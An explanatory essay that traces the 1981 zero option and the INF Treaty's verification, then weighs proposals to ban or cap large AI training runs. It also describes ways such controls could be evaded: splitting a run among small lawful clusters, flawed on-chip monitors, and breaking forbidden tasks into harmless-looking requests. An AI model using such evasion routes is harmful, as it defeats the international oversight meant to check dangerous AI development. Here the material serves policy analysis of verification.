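# Reagan's 1981 zero option and whether total bans on AI would be easier to verify than limits

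## From the zero option of 1981 to the INF Treaty

In November 1981, President Ronald Reagan proposed the zero option, under which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would keep any land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles. After six years of talks, interrupted for more than a year, the proposal became the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. The treaty was a total ban, permitting none of the missiles it named. The agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s had instead set limits, which permit a weapon up to a certain number. American officials preferred a ban partly because they thought it would be easier to verify. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI)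 now make a similar argument for halting AI development outright.

### The missiles and the 1979 decision

NATO was worried about the SS-20, a ballistic missile that Soviet forces began to deploy in 1977. It had a range of about 5,000 km, a mobile launcher and three warheads that could each hit a separate target. It replaced the SS-4 and SS-5, older missiles with one warhead each. NATO had no weapon in Europe with the same range and accuracy. Gottemoeller (2007) explains in *Looking Back* that European governments feared that after an SS-20 attack the alliance would have to choose between short-range weapons that could not reach Soviet territory and the American intercontinental force. A president might not use the intercontinental force, knowing that the Soviet Union would retaliate against American cities.

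In December 1979 NATO's members responded with what they called a dual-track decision. They would deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and meanwhile offer to negotiate with Moscow over missiles of this kind. According to *NATO Nuclear Forces*, a briefing for Congress (Sloan, 1981), the 572 would consist of 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, all in West Germany, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles spread over West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Each would carry a single warhead. The Pershing II could reach its target within minutes, while a cruise missile, in effect a small pilotless jet, flew far more slowly. The missiles' main purpose was to tie the American nuclear guarantee more firmly to Europe, and Sloan thought it misleading to describe them as a military counter to the SS-20. A government that wanted the missiles to strengthen that tie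 had grounds to dislike any bargain that removed them all.

### The offer of November 1981

In a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on 18 November 1981, twelve days before talks were due to open in Geneva, Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of Pershing II and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. *The Zero Option Proposal to the Soviets*, a White House memorandum by Skidmore (1987), includes the full text as an attachment. Reagan said that the three Soviet types carried 1,100 warheads, that a new SS-20 was entering service every week, and that the United States had no comparable missiles. He was therefore asking Moscow to scrap missiles already in service in return for the cancellation of a deployment that had not yet begun.

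The administration had adopted the proposal after an internal dispute. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense and a determined opponent of the SALT agreements, championed it. According to Time, he took an idea that came from Europe and extended it to SS-20s in Asia, because the mobile missiles could be moved west. Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted a limit instead, with a reduced SS-20 force and an equal number of American warheads. He objected that zero was not negotiable and would look like propaganda.

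Former officials still disagree about whether the zero option was designed to be refused. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* collects the most damaging recollections. Thomas Graham of the US arms control agency called the proposal "a formula for stalemate", adopted so that the talks would fail and the deployments go ahead. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, knew that some of its designers had believed Moscow would never accept it. Perle recalled that his superior, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, at first resisted the idea because he feared the Soviets would accept it. Other officials denied that they had designed it to be refused, though Boston Review found that all of them, including Reagan, connected it with the mass protests then taking place in Europe. On the evening of the speech, Richard Burt of the State Department joked to the peace campaigner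 Mary Kaldor that the administration had taken the idea from her movement's banners.

Papers from the autumn of 1981 are better evidence than memories. Allen's *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1981), a packet that Reagan's national security adviser circulated on 4 November, contains an unsigned October memorandum in favour of zero. Its author reasoned that a long stalemate would help the deployments most, provided it came from the Soviets refusing an American proposal that Europeans admired. He or she also called zero militarily and morally right and warned against dropping it after a few weeks. On 10 November an official wrote, in the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981), that by general consensus no conceivable agreement was both negotiable and in the American interest, so political aims came first. But the official also judged that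 the United States would be better off militarily if Moscow did accept zero. It seems that most of the people involved expected a refusal and planned to benefit from it, but had still chosen terms they could accept.

Reagan's own motives were probably simpler. According to Gottemoeller, he had asked for a proposal that would fit in a single sentence and sound "like real disarmament". Paul Nitze, who would lead the American delegation, liked zero for much the same reason, at least as a starting point. He told Time that the opening position had to fit in one paragraph of a speech and make an impression at home and abroad.

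Verification was also a reason for the zero option, but only in private. In the speech, Reagan asked for adequate verification of everything he was proposing and promised openness on long-range strategic arms, but he did not say that zero missiles would be easier to verify than some other number. The October memorandum in Allen's packet does say so. It lists easier verification fourth of six advantages, after three political ones concerning public opinion and the embarrassment of Moscow and its sympathisers. Reagan adopted the argument in a secret directive of September 1982, the White House's *Private INF Exchange*, which describes zero as the best way "to ensure effective verification". American officials therefore had the argument from the start and did not invent it for the final talks of 1987.

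No one had yet settled how to verify even a limit of zero. The CIA official recorded that the agencies agreed national technical means (a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals intelligence) would not be enough. They put off anything more specific until later in the negotiations. The obvious supplement was on-site inspection, in which one side's inspectors visit the other side's facilities. A participant quoted in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) recalled that the United States had never before asked for this in strategic negotiations with the Soviets, and that people at the time thought it unattainable.

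Moscow replied within a day. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets pour scorn on Reagan call*, the official news agency Tass called the offer "a mere propaganda ploy" meant to deadlock the talks. Reagan had put the Soviet advantage at six to one. Tass claimed rough parity by counting 700 American aircraft and 263 British and French missiles and bombers, none of which the zero option covered. This complaint about which weapons to count was central to the Soviet position for the next two years.

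### From equal limits to a worldwide ban

The zero option left the negotiators very little to trade. In the summer of 1982, on a private walk in the woods with his Soviet counterpart, Nitze tried to get round this by suggesting that the United States give up the Pershing II in return for a cut in SS-20s. Both governments rejected the idea. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* described the zero option at this stage as a millstone round the administration's neck, because an absolute position is hard to compromise on.

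In March 1983, under pressure from nervous allies, the United States offered an equal worldwide limit on warheads, at any level between zero and 572 that the Soviets would accept. *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988) gives the arms control agency's own history of what followed. The Soviets would not name a number. The Americans then suggested several between 50 and 450, and on 15 November they proposed 420, which matched the number of SS-20 warheads that Moscow had offered to keep in the western Soviet Union. The Soviets rejected that too. The limit failed for a reason unrelated to verification. Any equal ceiling above zero allowed some American missiles into Europe, and every Soviet proposal of the period aimed to keep all of them out.

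On 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived at their European bases, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Both sides kept deploying missiles. The CIA had counted 252 SS-20 launchers in November 1981, and *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on United States-Soviet Union Negotiations* (Speakes, 1982) put the number at 333 in December 1982. By January 1985 there were at least 396, against 102 American missiles in Europe.

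Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. Moscow now tied any agreement on intermediate-range missiles to strategic arms and to Reagan's planned missile defences. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev settled on a formula that banned intermediate-range missiles in Europe and limited each side to 100 warheads elsewhere, with the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones on American soil. The summit then broke down over missile defence, and the whole package failed, including this formula.

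Gorbachev separated the missiles from the other questions at the end of February 1987. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, uses Soviet and American documents to show that the Soviets then pressed for a global ban while the Americans hesitated. In April Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that he could agree to a worldwide ban on both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles. Shultz did not take this up, most likely because he had no instructions to do so. Two days later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, complained to the Politburo that the Americans wanted to keep their 100 and opposed a global zero. NATO's ministers endorsed the ban on shorter-range missiles in June, after a debate in which Margaret Thatcher was the most doubtful. Gorbachev put the "double global zero" to the Politburo on 9 July and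 announced it on 23 July, which meant giving up the last SS-20s in Asia. In August Chancellor Helmut Kohl offered to give up West Germany's own Pershing missiles once the American and Soviet ones had gone.

Why Moscow agreed is still disputed. The arms control agency's history, which Staples sent out a few months after the signing, credits American persistence and allied solidarity, and the Soviets did have no American missiles to bargain away until late 1983. Soviet papers suggest other reasons. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to untie the package because Reagan was weak at home and only a large new initiative could produce a treaty before he left office. Gorbachev himself, in notes quoted by Boston Review, called the step a response to world public opinion. These explanations are compatible, and none gives much weight to how easy it would be to verify a total ban. Verification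 did affect the pace, though, because the Soviets surprised the Americans in 1987 by accepting intrusive inspection, which removed an obstacle that had looked insurmountable.

### What the treaty covered, and how it ended

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, anywhere in the world, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. Weinberger had argued for keeping some missiles with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him. For the first time, each superpower admitted the other's inspectors to its missile sites. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, more than twice as many in total as the United States, which destroyed 677 and 169.

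The ban did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines and aircraft, even missiles nearly identical to the banned ones, nor did it cover British and French forces. Ryan (2017) points out in *After the INF Treaty* that the treaty's text mentions warheads only to exempt them from destruction.

One of these gaps led to the treaty's end. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned, which Russia calls the 9M729 and NATO calls the SSC-8. In 2017 American officials told reporters that Russia had deployed two battalions of the missile. The State Department told Moscow that it had the coordinates of the tests and the names of the manufacturers, but it would not publish the evidence for fear of exposing its sources. Ryan reasoned from press reports that the missile was a land version of the Kalibr, a naval cruise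 missile that Russia had fired in Syria. If so, it could certainly fly further than 500 km. Russia denied any violation, and in January 2019 its defence ministry put the missile's maximum range at 480 km. The 500 km limit had also caused a dispute in 1987, when Soviet negotiators maintained that their SS-23 could fly only 400 km and so fell outside the ban. Gorbachev then gave way and had 239 of them destroyed.

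Russia made accusations of its own. The most serious concerned an American missile-defence site in Romania, which used a type of launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles at sea. The United States replied that the land-based launchers could not fire them without new software and other changes. Thielmann (2017), in *Can the INF Treaty Survive?*, thought that mutual visits might settle both disputes, with Russian inspectors going to the Romanian site and American inspectors to the suspected Russian deployments. Neither side had a standing right to such visits by then, because the treaty's inspection regime had ended in 2001. Thielmann thought national technical means could probably show whether Russia had deployed a new missile, but that it was harder to prove how far one had flown in a past test.

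Political support for the treaty had also weakened. Vladimir Putin complained in October 2017 that it had amounted to one-sided disarmament, because it permitted sea- and air-launched missiles, which the United States already had and the Soviet Union did not. Other Russian critics noted that several of Russia's neighbours had intermediate-range missiles and were not parties to the treaty. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019 with the range of the 9M729 still in dispute.

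## Why a total ban can be easier to verify than a limit

American officials kept the verification argument private in 1981 but used it in negotiations in 1987. The Reykjavik formula left the Soviet Union 100 warheads, which meant 33 SS-20s. In Moscow that April, and then in Geneva, American negotiators urged the Soviets to give up these last missiles too. According to the arms control agency's history that Staples circulated, the negotiators reasoned that a treaty banning missiles is simpler to monitor than one that lets each side keep some.

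Shultz made much the same argument in public in November 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification--With Strategic Arms, Job Gets Tougher*, he argued that a total ban is easier to police than a numerical limit on weapons. Edward Rowny, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, recalled in an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Japanese and Chinese diplomats had used the argument too. They told Moscow that the treaty would have trouble over verification in the US Senate, and that zero was easier to verify than a finite number. Rowny thought this was clever of them, since they really wanted to avoid being targeted by the SS-20s in Asia.

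### The argument in three premises

Fetter and Garwin (1989) stated the officials' argument more fully than the officials did, in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*. The argument has three premises.

One confirmed sighting of a missile proves a breach of a total ban, but under a limit the missile may be one of those allowed, so the inspecting side has to count the whole force. That is hard to do with mobile missiles that spend much of their time under cover. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a packet of papers on monitoring the treaty, includes a New York City Tribune report on the differing American estimates. The Soviets declared 650 SS-20 missiles. The CIA and the State Department had expected 550 to 600, while the Defense Intelligence Agency believed there were between 1,000 and 1,200. With errors that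 large, no agency could have told whether the Soviet Union was keeping 33 missiles or 43.

A total ban also outlaws production and flight tests, so either one is evidence of a breach. Under a limit, the owner may keep building replacements, test-firing missiles and training crews. Fetter and Garwin warned that this lawful work could hide secret deployments or prepare for a sudden break-out. American negotiators objected when the Soviets asked to destroy some missiles by launching them, because data from the flights might help keep a secret force reliable. The two sides eventually allowed up to 100 such launches each, all within the first six months, and barred nearly all use of the flight data.

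Finally, a ban leaves no legal missiles among which a government could hide illegal ones. Legal missiles need depots, repair shops and trained crews, and an illegal missile can use them too. Under a ban, a government that cheats must build and run all of this in secret.

### An invented example

Suppose that each satellite survey has a 0.05 chance of spotting any given Soviet missile, independently of the others. Apart from the 33 missiles of the Reykjavik formula, the numbers are invented. If the Soviets keep to 33, a survey will spot 33 × 0.05 = 1.65 missiles on average. If they secretly keep ten more, the average rises by half a missile, to 43 × 0.05 = 2.15. Results vary by more than that from one survey to the next by chance alone. Analysts could average many surveys, but they would need 65 to 70 of them to have a 92% chance of noticing the extra ten, even if they accepted a 5% risk of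 a false accusation.

Under a ban, the ten hidden missiles are the only ones left. The chance that a survey misses all ten is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 0.60, so the chance of seeing at least one is 40%. Over five surveys, that chance rises to 92%. There is also no risk of a false accusation, provided the analysts can recognise the missile.

Five surveys have only a 23% chance of spotting a single hidden missile, so a ban does little against small-scale cheating. The assumed 0.05 chance of spotting a given missile in one survey may also be too high, because a government will hide banned missiles better than lawful ones. The Tribune reported that most internal American assessments had found very little ability to discover mobile missiles that the Soviets wanted to hide. If the chance per missile is 0.005, five surveys will find at least one of the ten only 22% of the time.

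Fetter and Garwin made a similar calculation for a limit, and the result weakens the case for zero. They proposed fixing a tag that was hard to copy or remove to every missile the treaty allowed, or to its canister. Any untagged missile would then prove a violation, just as any missile does under a ban. They imagined 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area, with inspections that each covered 1% of the area and had a 20% chance of finding a missile in the part covered. Four inspections a year would give an 80% chance of discovering the violation within two years, however many missiles the treaty allowed. So the ban in the example is easier to verify because inspectors can recognize an illegal missile on sight, and a carefully designed limit can make that possible too. A ban would still have its other advantages. Under a limit, crews could train on tagged missiles while an untagged reserve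 stayed hidden until shortly before a war.

The INF Treaty used a related rule during the three years in which missiles still existed, when it was in effect a total ban outside listed places from the first day. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) explains that each side had to list its bases and support facilities, and that an intermediate-range missile anywhere else would be a violation unless it was in transit between them.

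### Nitze's standard

Whether a 23% chance of detection is good enough depends on how much one missile matters. Nitze, by then a special adviser to Reagan, told the Senate that the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This standard, which Fetter and Oelrich quote from the hearing record in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, does not require detecting every violation.

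In a speech a week after the signing, Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile on their territory. But he argued that they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain the necessary bases without being detected, and so could not keep a force that mattered. Senator Jesse Helms replied with Defense Intelligence Agency figures, which implied that up to 300 missiles were missing from the Soviet declaration. Belcher (1988) reported in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* that Nitze told Helms's committee a significant secret force would be possible only at great cost and risk, and with steadily falling reliability. Nitze's answer relies much more on the ban on flight tests than on the chance of spotting a missile. It is also stronger for a force that has to last ten years than for one that a government means to use within months.

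The same standard also makes limits easier to verify. The next round of talks aimed to cut long-range forces to about 6,000 warheads on each side. John Rhinelander, a lawyer who had worked on the 1972 treaty on missile defences, told the Los Angeles Times that checking that neither side had 6,001 would be almost impossibly cumbersome. Earlier treaties had avoided this problem through a tacit understanding that gross violations could be detected and small ones had no military significance. A rough count can therefore be enough to verify a high limit. A ban has its greatest advantage over a low limit, such as 33 missiles, because ten extra would enlarge the force by almost a third.

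Whether a violation is significant also depends on which weapons everyone else keeps. Nitze pointed out that about 4,000 nuclear warheads would remain in Europe for NATO's defence after the missiles had gone, so a handful of hidden SS-20s would have changed little. Fetter and Oelrich estimated that even if every state had given up all its nuclear weapons, a cheat would need between several dozen and a hundred deliverable weapons to gain anything lasting. Many people assume instead that a single hidden bomb would be intolerable in such a world. If Fetter and Oelrich are wrong, a ban on all nuclear weapons would need far better odds of detection than the INF Treaty did.

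### American demands before and after the ban

The agency's history allows a test of the argument, because American negotiators wrote verification proposals for a limit and then revised them for a ban. They presented the original proposals in March 1987, four months before Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban.

| | American proposals, March 1987 | Treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles each side could keep | Enough for 100 warheads | None |
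| Production and flight tests | Lawful, with unencrypted broadcast of test data | Unlawful |
| Declared sites | Short-notice inspection | Short-notice inspection |
| Undeclared sites | Suspect-site inspection | No inspection |
| Missile plants | Continuous monitoring | Continuous portal monitoring at one plant in each country |

Most of the changes fit the argument. The negotiators could not ban production and flight tests while each side was going to keep some missiles, because those missiles would need both. Once a ban on both was possible, continuous portal monitoring, in which inspectors stay permanently at a factory's exits, no longer seemed essential. The Americans also gave up suspect-site inspection, the right to visit places the other side had not declared. In a statement of 14 September (Reagan Library, 1987), Reagan described the new verification rules as "tailored to a double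 global zero outcome". The White House told Time that a worldwide ban would leave no factories or operating launch sites to inspect.

That explanation is incomplete, because suspect-site inspections are mainly meant to find factories and launch sites that are not supposed to exist. The agency's history gives another reason. Inspection rights would be mutual, so officials weighed the benefits against having Soviet inspectors enter sensitive facilities and private property in the United States. Time had reported this more bluntly at the beginning of September. Washington had demanded inspections of factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice, and some hard-liners had hoped this would make Moscow reject the treaty. Then Shevardnadze himself proposed very strict inspections. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies now feared that the Soviets would accept the American proposal and objected to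 it, and a Pentagon official said that the idea of Soviet inspectors in an American missile factory "drove our people up the wall".

The two explanations are hard to separate, because the Soviets became more willing to accept inspection in the same summer that they accepted the ban. The best evidence that the ban mattered comes from the talks on long-range weapons. Nitze said in his December speech that the Soviets had agreed in principle to suspect-site inspections in those talks, and that the inspections were necessary because the treaty would limit weapons rather than ban them. If American officials had cared only about protecting secrets, they would have had the same reason to avoid such inspections in both treaties. Fear of Soviet inspectors probably made them want to drop the demand, and the ban let them do so without weakening verification unacceptably.

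### The SS-20 and the SS-25

Continuous portal monitoring came back in October 1987, when the Soviets disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked like the first stage of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover. The Soviets said the two stages were not interchangeable, but an inspector could not easily tell them apart by eye. The plant at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, adds that the two missiles' canisters were similar in size and weight, and that both missiles left the plant in similar railway cars.

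This undermined the premise that a single sighting proves a breach. An American who saw a large canister leave Votkinsk could not know whether the missile inside was lawful. It also meant that there was a lawful stock to hide among after all, because a Soviet unit could in principle keep SS-20s at an SS-25 base. The Soviets themselves proposed that American inspectors should watch the plant, and the two sides then worked out the details:

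- Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country, around the clock, for as long as 13 years. The inspectors could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant.
- At Votkinsk, the Americans could take an image of the contents of every missile canister that came out. They could also have eight canisters a year opened, to look at the missile and measure its stages. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 three, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 cm.
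- Up to six times a year while the missiles were being eliminated, the United States could ask the Soviets to open the roofs of the garages at an SS-25 base and bring out the missiles, so that satellites could check them. The White House explained that on-site inspectors had no right to visit these bases.

In return, Soviet inspectors went to a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. They had no look-alike missile to watch for there. Harahan says the United States accepted the arrangement for the sake of reciprocity.

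Even with a total ban, verification was a large undertaking. Early estimates were that the American side would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, and its inspectors had to visit 130 Soviet sites in the first 60 days. The treaty also needed special rules for lawful rockets of a similar range. For example, each side could keep up to 35 launchers for research boosters, mainly so that the United States could test missile defences. The later dispute over the range of the 9M729 had a similar cause, because a lawful missile might look the same as a banned one.

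### When a wider ban is harder to verify

A ban can also become harder to verify as it becomes more complete. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, which would also have given both sides opportunities to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than the results of technical calculations.

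The negotiators could not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests out. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, note that the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and that the parties verified it by national technical means alone. The partial ban was easier to verify because it covered only tests that were easy to detect from a distance. An earthquake could be mistaken for a forbidden underground test, much as the lawful SS-25 could later be mistaken for a forbidden missile.

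Limits on easily visible weapons can also be simple to verify. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the SALT limits on missile launchers relied entirely on national technical means. Missile silos and submarines were hard to conceal from satellites, so each side could count the other's without sending inspectors. How visible and distinctive a weapon is seems to matter at least as much as whether the permitted number is zero.

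One recent attempt to compare treaties numerically is easy to misread on this point. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used an Uppsala University database to score 31 arms control agreements between 0 and 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features of each treaty:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors have
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
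- whether inspections happen automatically or a party can delay or refuse them
- provisions on national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the verification covers

The INF Treaty scores 53.74. START I, the 1991 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, scores 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a total ban, scores 18.82.

These figures measure what the negotiators wrote into each treaty, not how easy the treaty is to verify. A high score may mean that verification was difficult and the parties built a large system to handle it. START I scores five points higher, which fits Nitze's claim that a limit needs more inspection than a ban, but the gap is small and depends on weights the researchers chose. They attribute the high scores of the American-Soviet treaties mainly to politics, because two equal rivals each had the incentive and power to demand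 strict verification from the other.

The Biological Weapons Convention scores low because its members have never agreed on a verification system. Daley explains that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. Finding a fermenter therefore doesn't prove a violation, and a closer inspection may expose a company's secrets. Negotiations over a verification protocol also broke down over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

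## Bans and limits on large AI training runs

A rule on AI training faces the same difficulty as the ban on biological weapons, because the same equipment can do both forbidden and lawful work. During training, computers process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how an AI model behaves. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training and inference both consist mostly of simple arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

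Many proposals would restrict training compute, the total number of operations in a training run. Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ are useful in practice. A single chip would therefore need almost 8,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. A developer would need about 32,000 connected chips, with a great deal of power and cooling, to finish in three months. Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", and without that visibility governments would have little chance of checking compliance with a rule on training.

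### The case for stopping outright

The AI researcher David Krueger made an argument much like Shultz's in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026). He defines stopping AI as an international treaty to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. He argues that this would be an easier way than regulation to reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level, setting aside the political problem of getting governments to agree. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China that lets some AI development continue, and describes what could go wrong with it.

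Factories would still be producing chips, so a government could divert a few at a time or build a secret factory. If a shipment disappeared and the Americans said they had lost it, China would have to believe them or the agreement might collapse. The two governments would also have to agree on which computations to authorise. The simplest rule would let existing models run and forbid further training, which Krueger regards as a form of stopping, though perhaps not a sufficient one. A more flexible rule would need shared safety standards, but no set of tests can yet show that a model will not "go rogue", and each country would have reason to favour tests that suited its own models.

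His last point concerns breakout time, the time a party needs to get a dangerous system once it starts to break the agreement. A government that already has the chips can renounce the treaty and start training. Krueger thinks training a more powerful model might take months, and adapting an existing one only days. If the chips and factories no longer existed, rebuilding them would take years, which would leave time to negotiate.

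Most of this matches the case for the missile ban, which was that under a limit, lawful missiles and lawful production would give a cheating state cover and a head start. The problem of safety standards is new, since nobody in 1987 had to decide whether a particular SS-20 was safe.

Krueger does not mention the INF Treaty. Other writers on AI refer to it, but do not seem to have cited the zero option itself as a model for a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the treaty's inspections as a precedent for monitoring chip factories and data centres, and argues for a halt on separate grounds. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the AI company Anthropic pointed to agreements on intermediate-range missiles as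 a loose model for slowing or pausing AI development, but gave few specifics.

David Manheim replied in *Treaties regulations and research can be complements* that he largely agreed with Krueger but thought it a mistake to set treaties against regulation. He argued that domestic law is the right tool for fraud, discrimination and liability, but that no single country's law can end a race between great powers. Domestic rules can also force companies to accept audits that a treaty would need, and research can supply the measurements. Krueger answered that he had not meant to oppose the two, and that stopping is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI significantly. This claim is narrower than Krueger's title suggests, because it compares a ban with regulation strict enough to remove most of the danger. Weaker regulation with smaller aims may well be easier than either.

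One reader of Krueger's essay objected that a pause would leave AI development to rogue actors and secret projects, whereas safety testing keeps it with visible companies. The missile argument counts against this objection for large projects, since a secret data centre is easier to recognise as a violation when no lawful ones exist. The objection is stronger for projects small enough to escape notice.

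### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty, so readers can check their argument against actual rules. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task) a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body.

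The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit the training code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to register their clusters and would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. These requirements resemble the INF rule on listed bases. A larger cluster anywhere else would be a violation, whatever its use, so the agreement works as a total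 ban outside the declared sites, and one confirmed sighting is enough to establish a violation.

The allowance of 16 chips follows from the compute thresholds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ and would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP.

| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 chips | Chips needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
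| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring starts above this | 18 days | 10 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ceiling for retraining older models | 6 months | 96 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceiling for new models | 5 years | 965 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Forbidden | 495 years | 96,000 |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴, because they assume less precise arithmetic and somewhat busier chips. At either speed, a lawful unmonitored cluster is too slow to be much use for training a forbidden new model, but it could retrain an old one past the ceiling of 10²³ FLOP in six months at the slower rate or about ten weeks at the faster. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The draft outlaws this kind of retraining, but inspectors would not be monitoring the chips.

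The larger a cluster is, the harder it is for a government to hide. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s or the equivalent are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 96,000 chips for a month, or 8,000 for a year, so it would have a fair chance of being noticed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need fewer than 1,000 chips for a month, or about 80 for a year.

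The ban is fairly easy to verify for the largest training runs, but verification is doubtful for runs near the threshold. That may be good enough by Nitze's standard, because a model trained just above the threshold would probably not change much. Developers have already released models trained with four or five times as much compute. This reasoning would fail if better algorithms made small runs more dangerous.

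A government could also split one run among many small clusters. Sixty lawful clusters of 16 chips could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, if slow connections did not delay them too much. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together on the same task, so this would be a violation, but each site would look lawful on its own. Ron Bodkin, commenting on Manheim's essay, pointed out that the proposal has no way to detect such decentralised training.

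### Telling training from inference

Scher and colleagues call their proposed agreement a halt, but it is partly a limit inside the declared sites, where existing models would keep running on chips that could also train new ones. Activity at a data centre would therefore not show whether it was training a new model, much as a canister leaving Votkinsk could have held either a banned SS-20 or a permitted SS-25.

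Watching the exits, as inspectors did at Votkinsk, would not work as well for AI training, because a finished model is a file that can leave a building through a cable. Scher and colleagues think that power use, heat and network traffic would give outside observers some clues, but that reasonable assurance would probably require inspectors, cameras or monitoring devices inside the building.

Some of these checks are available now. Inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off, and the draft relies on this whenever they cannot establish what the chips are doing. Engineers could also connect small groups of chips with slow cables. This would prevent large-scale training, in which large numbers of chips must constantly exchange results, but allow inference, because a small group can answer a user's question on its own. This works for the training methods of 2025, but a method that needed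 less communication would defeat it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, already makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because much of the work consists of running the model.

Operators could also declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some jobs to check the declarations. Scher and colleagues list this as one possible method but leave the choice to the technical body, and they say research on verification is at an early stage.

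Secure monitoring devices built into the chips would let inspectors check them remotely, but these devices are further off. Current versions probably have flaws that an owner could exploit. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that devices able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress. They hoped that fitting such devices to existing chips would take only one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

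The least developed check is on what the models do during inference. AI companies already look for users who are trying to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how much they miss. Scher and colleagues considered the problem manageable because the models that existed in August 2025 were not obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption now looks weak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors.

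Krueger had raised the same difficulty. A developer can make an existing model more powerful without any training by giving it better tools and instructions, and can break a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. An agreement that leaves existing models running would also have to cover such uses, which are much harder to detect than a large training run.

### Removing the chips

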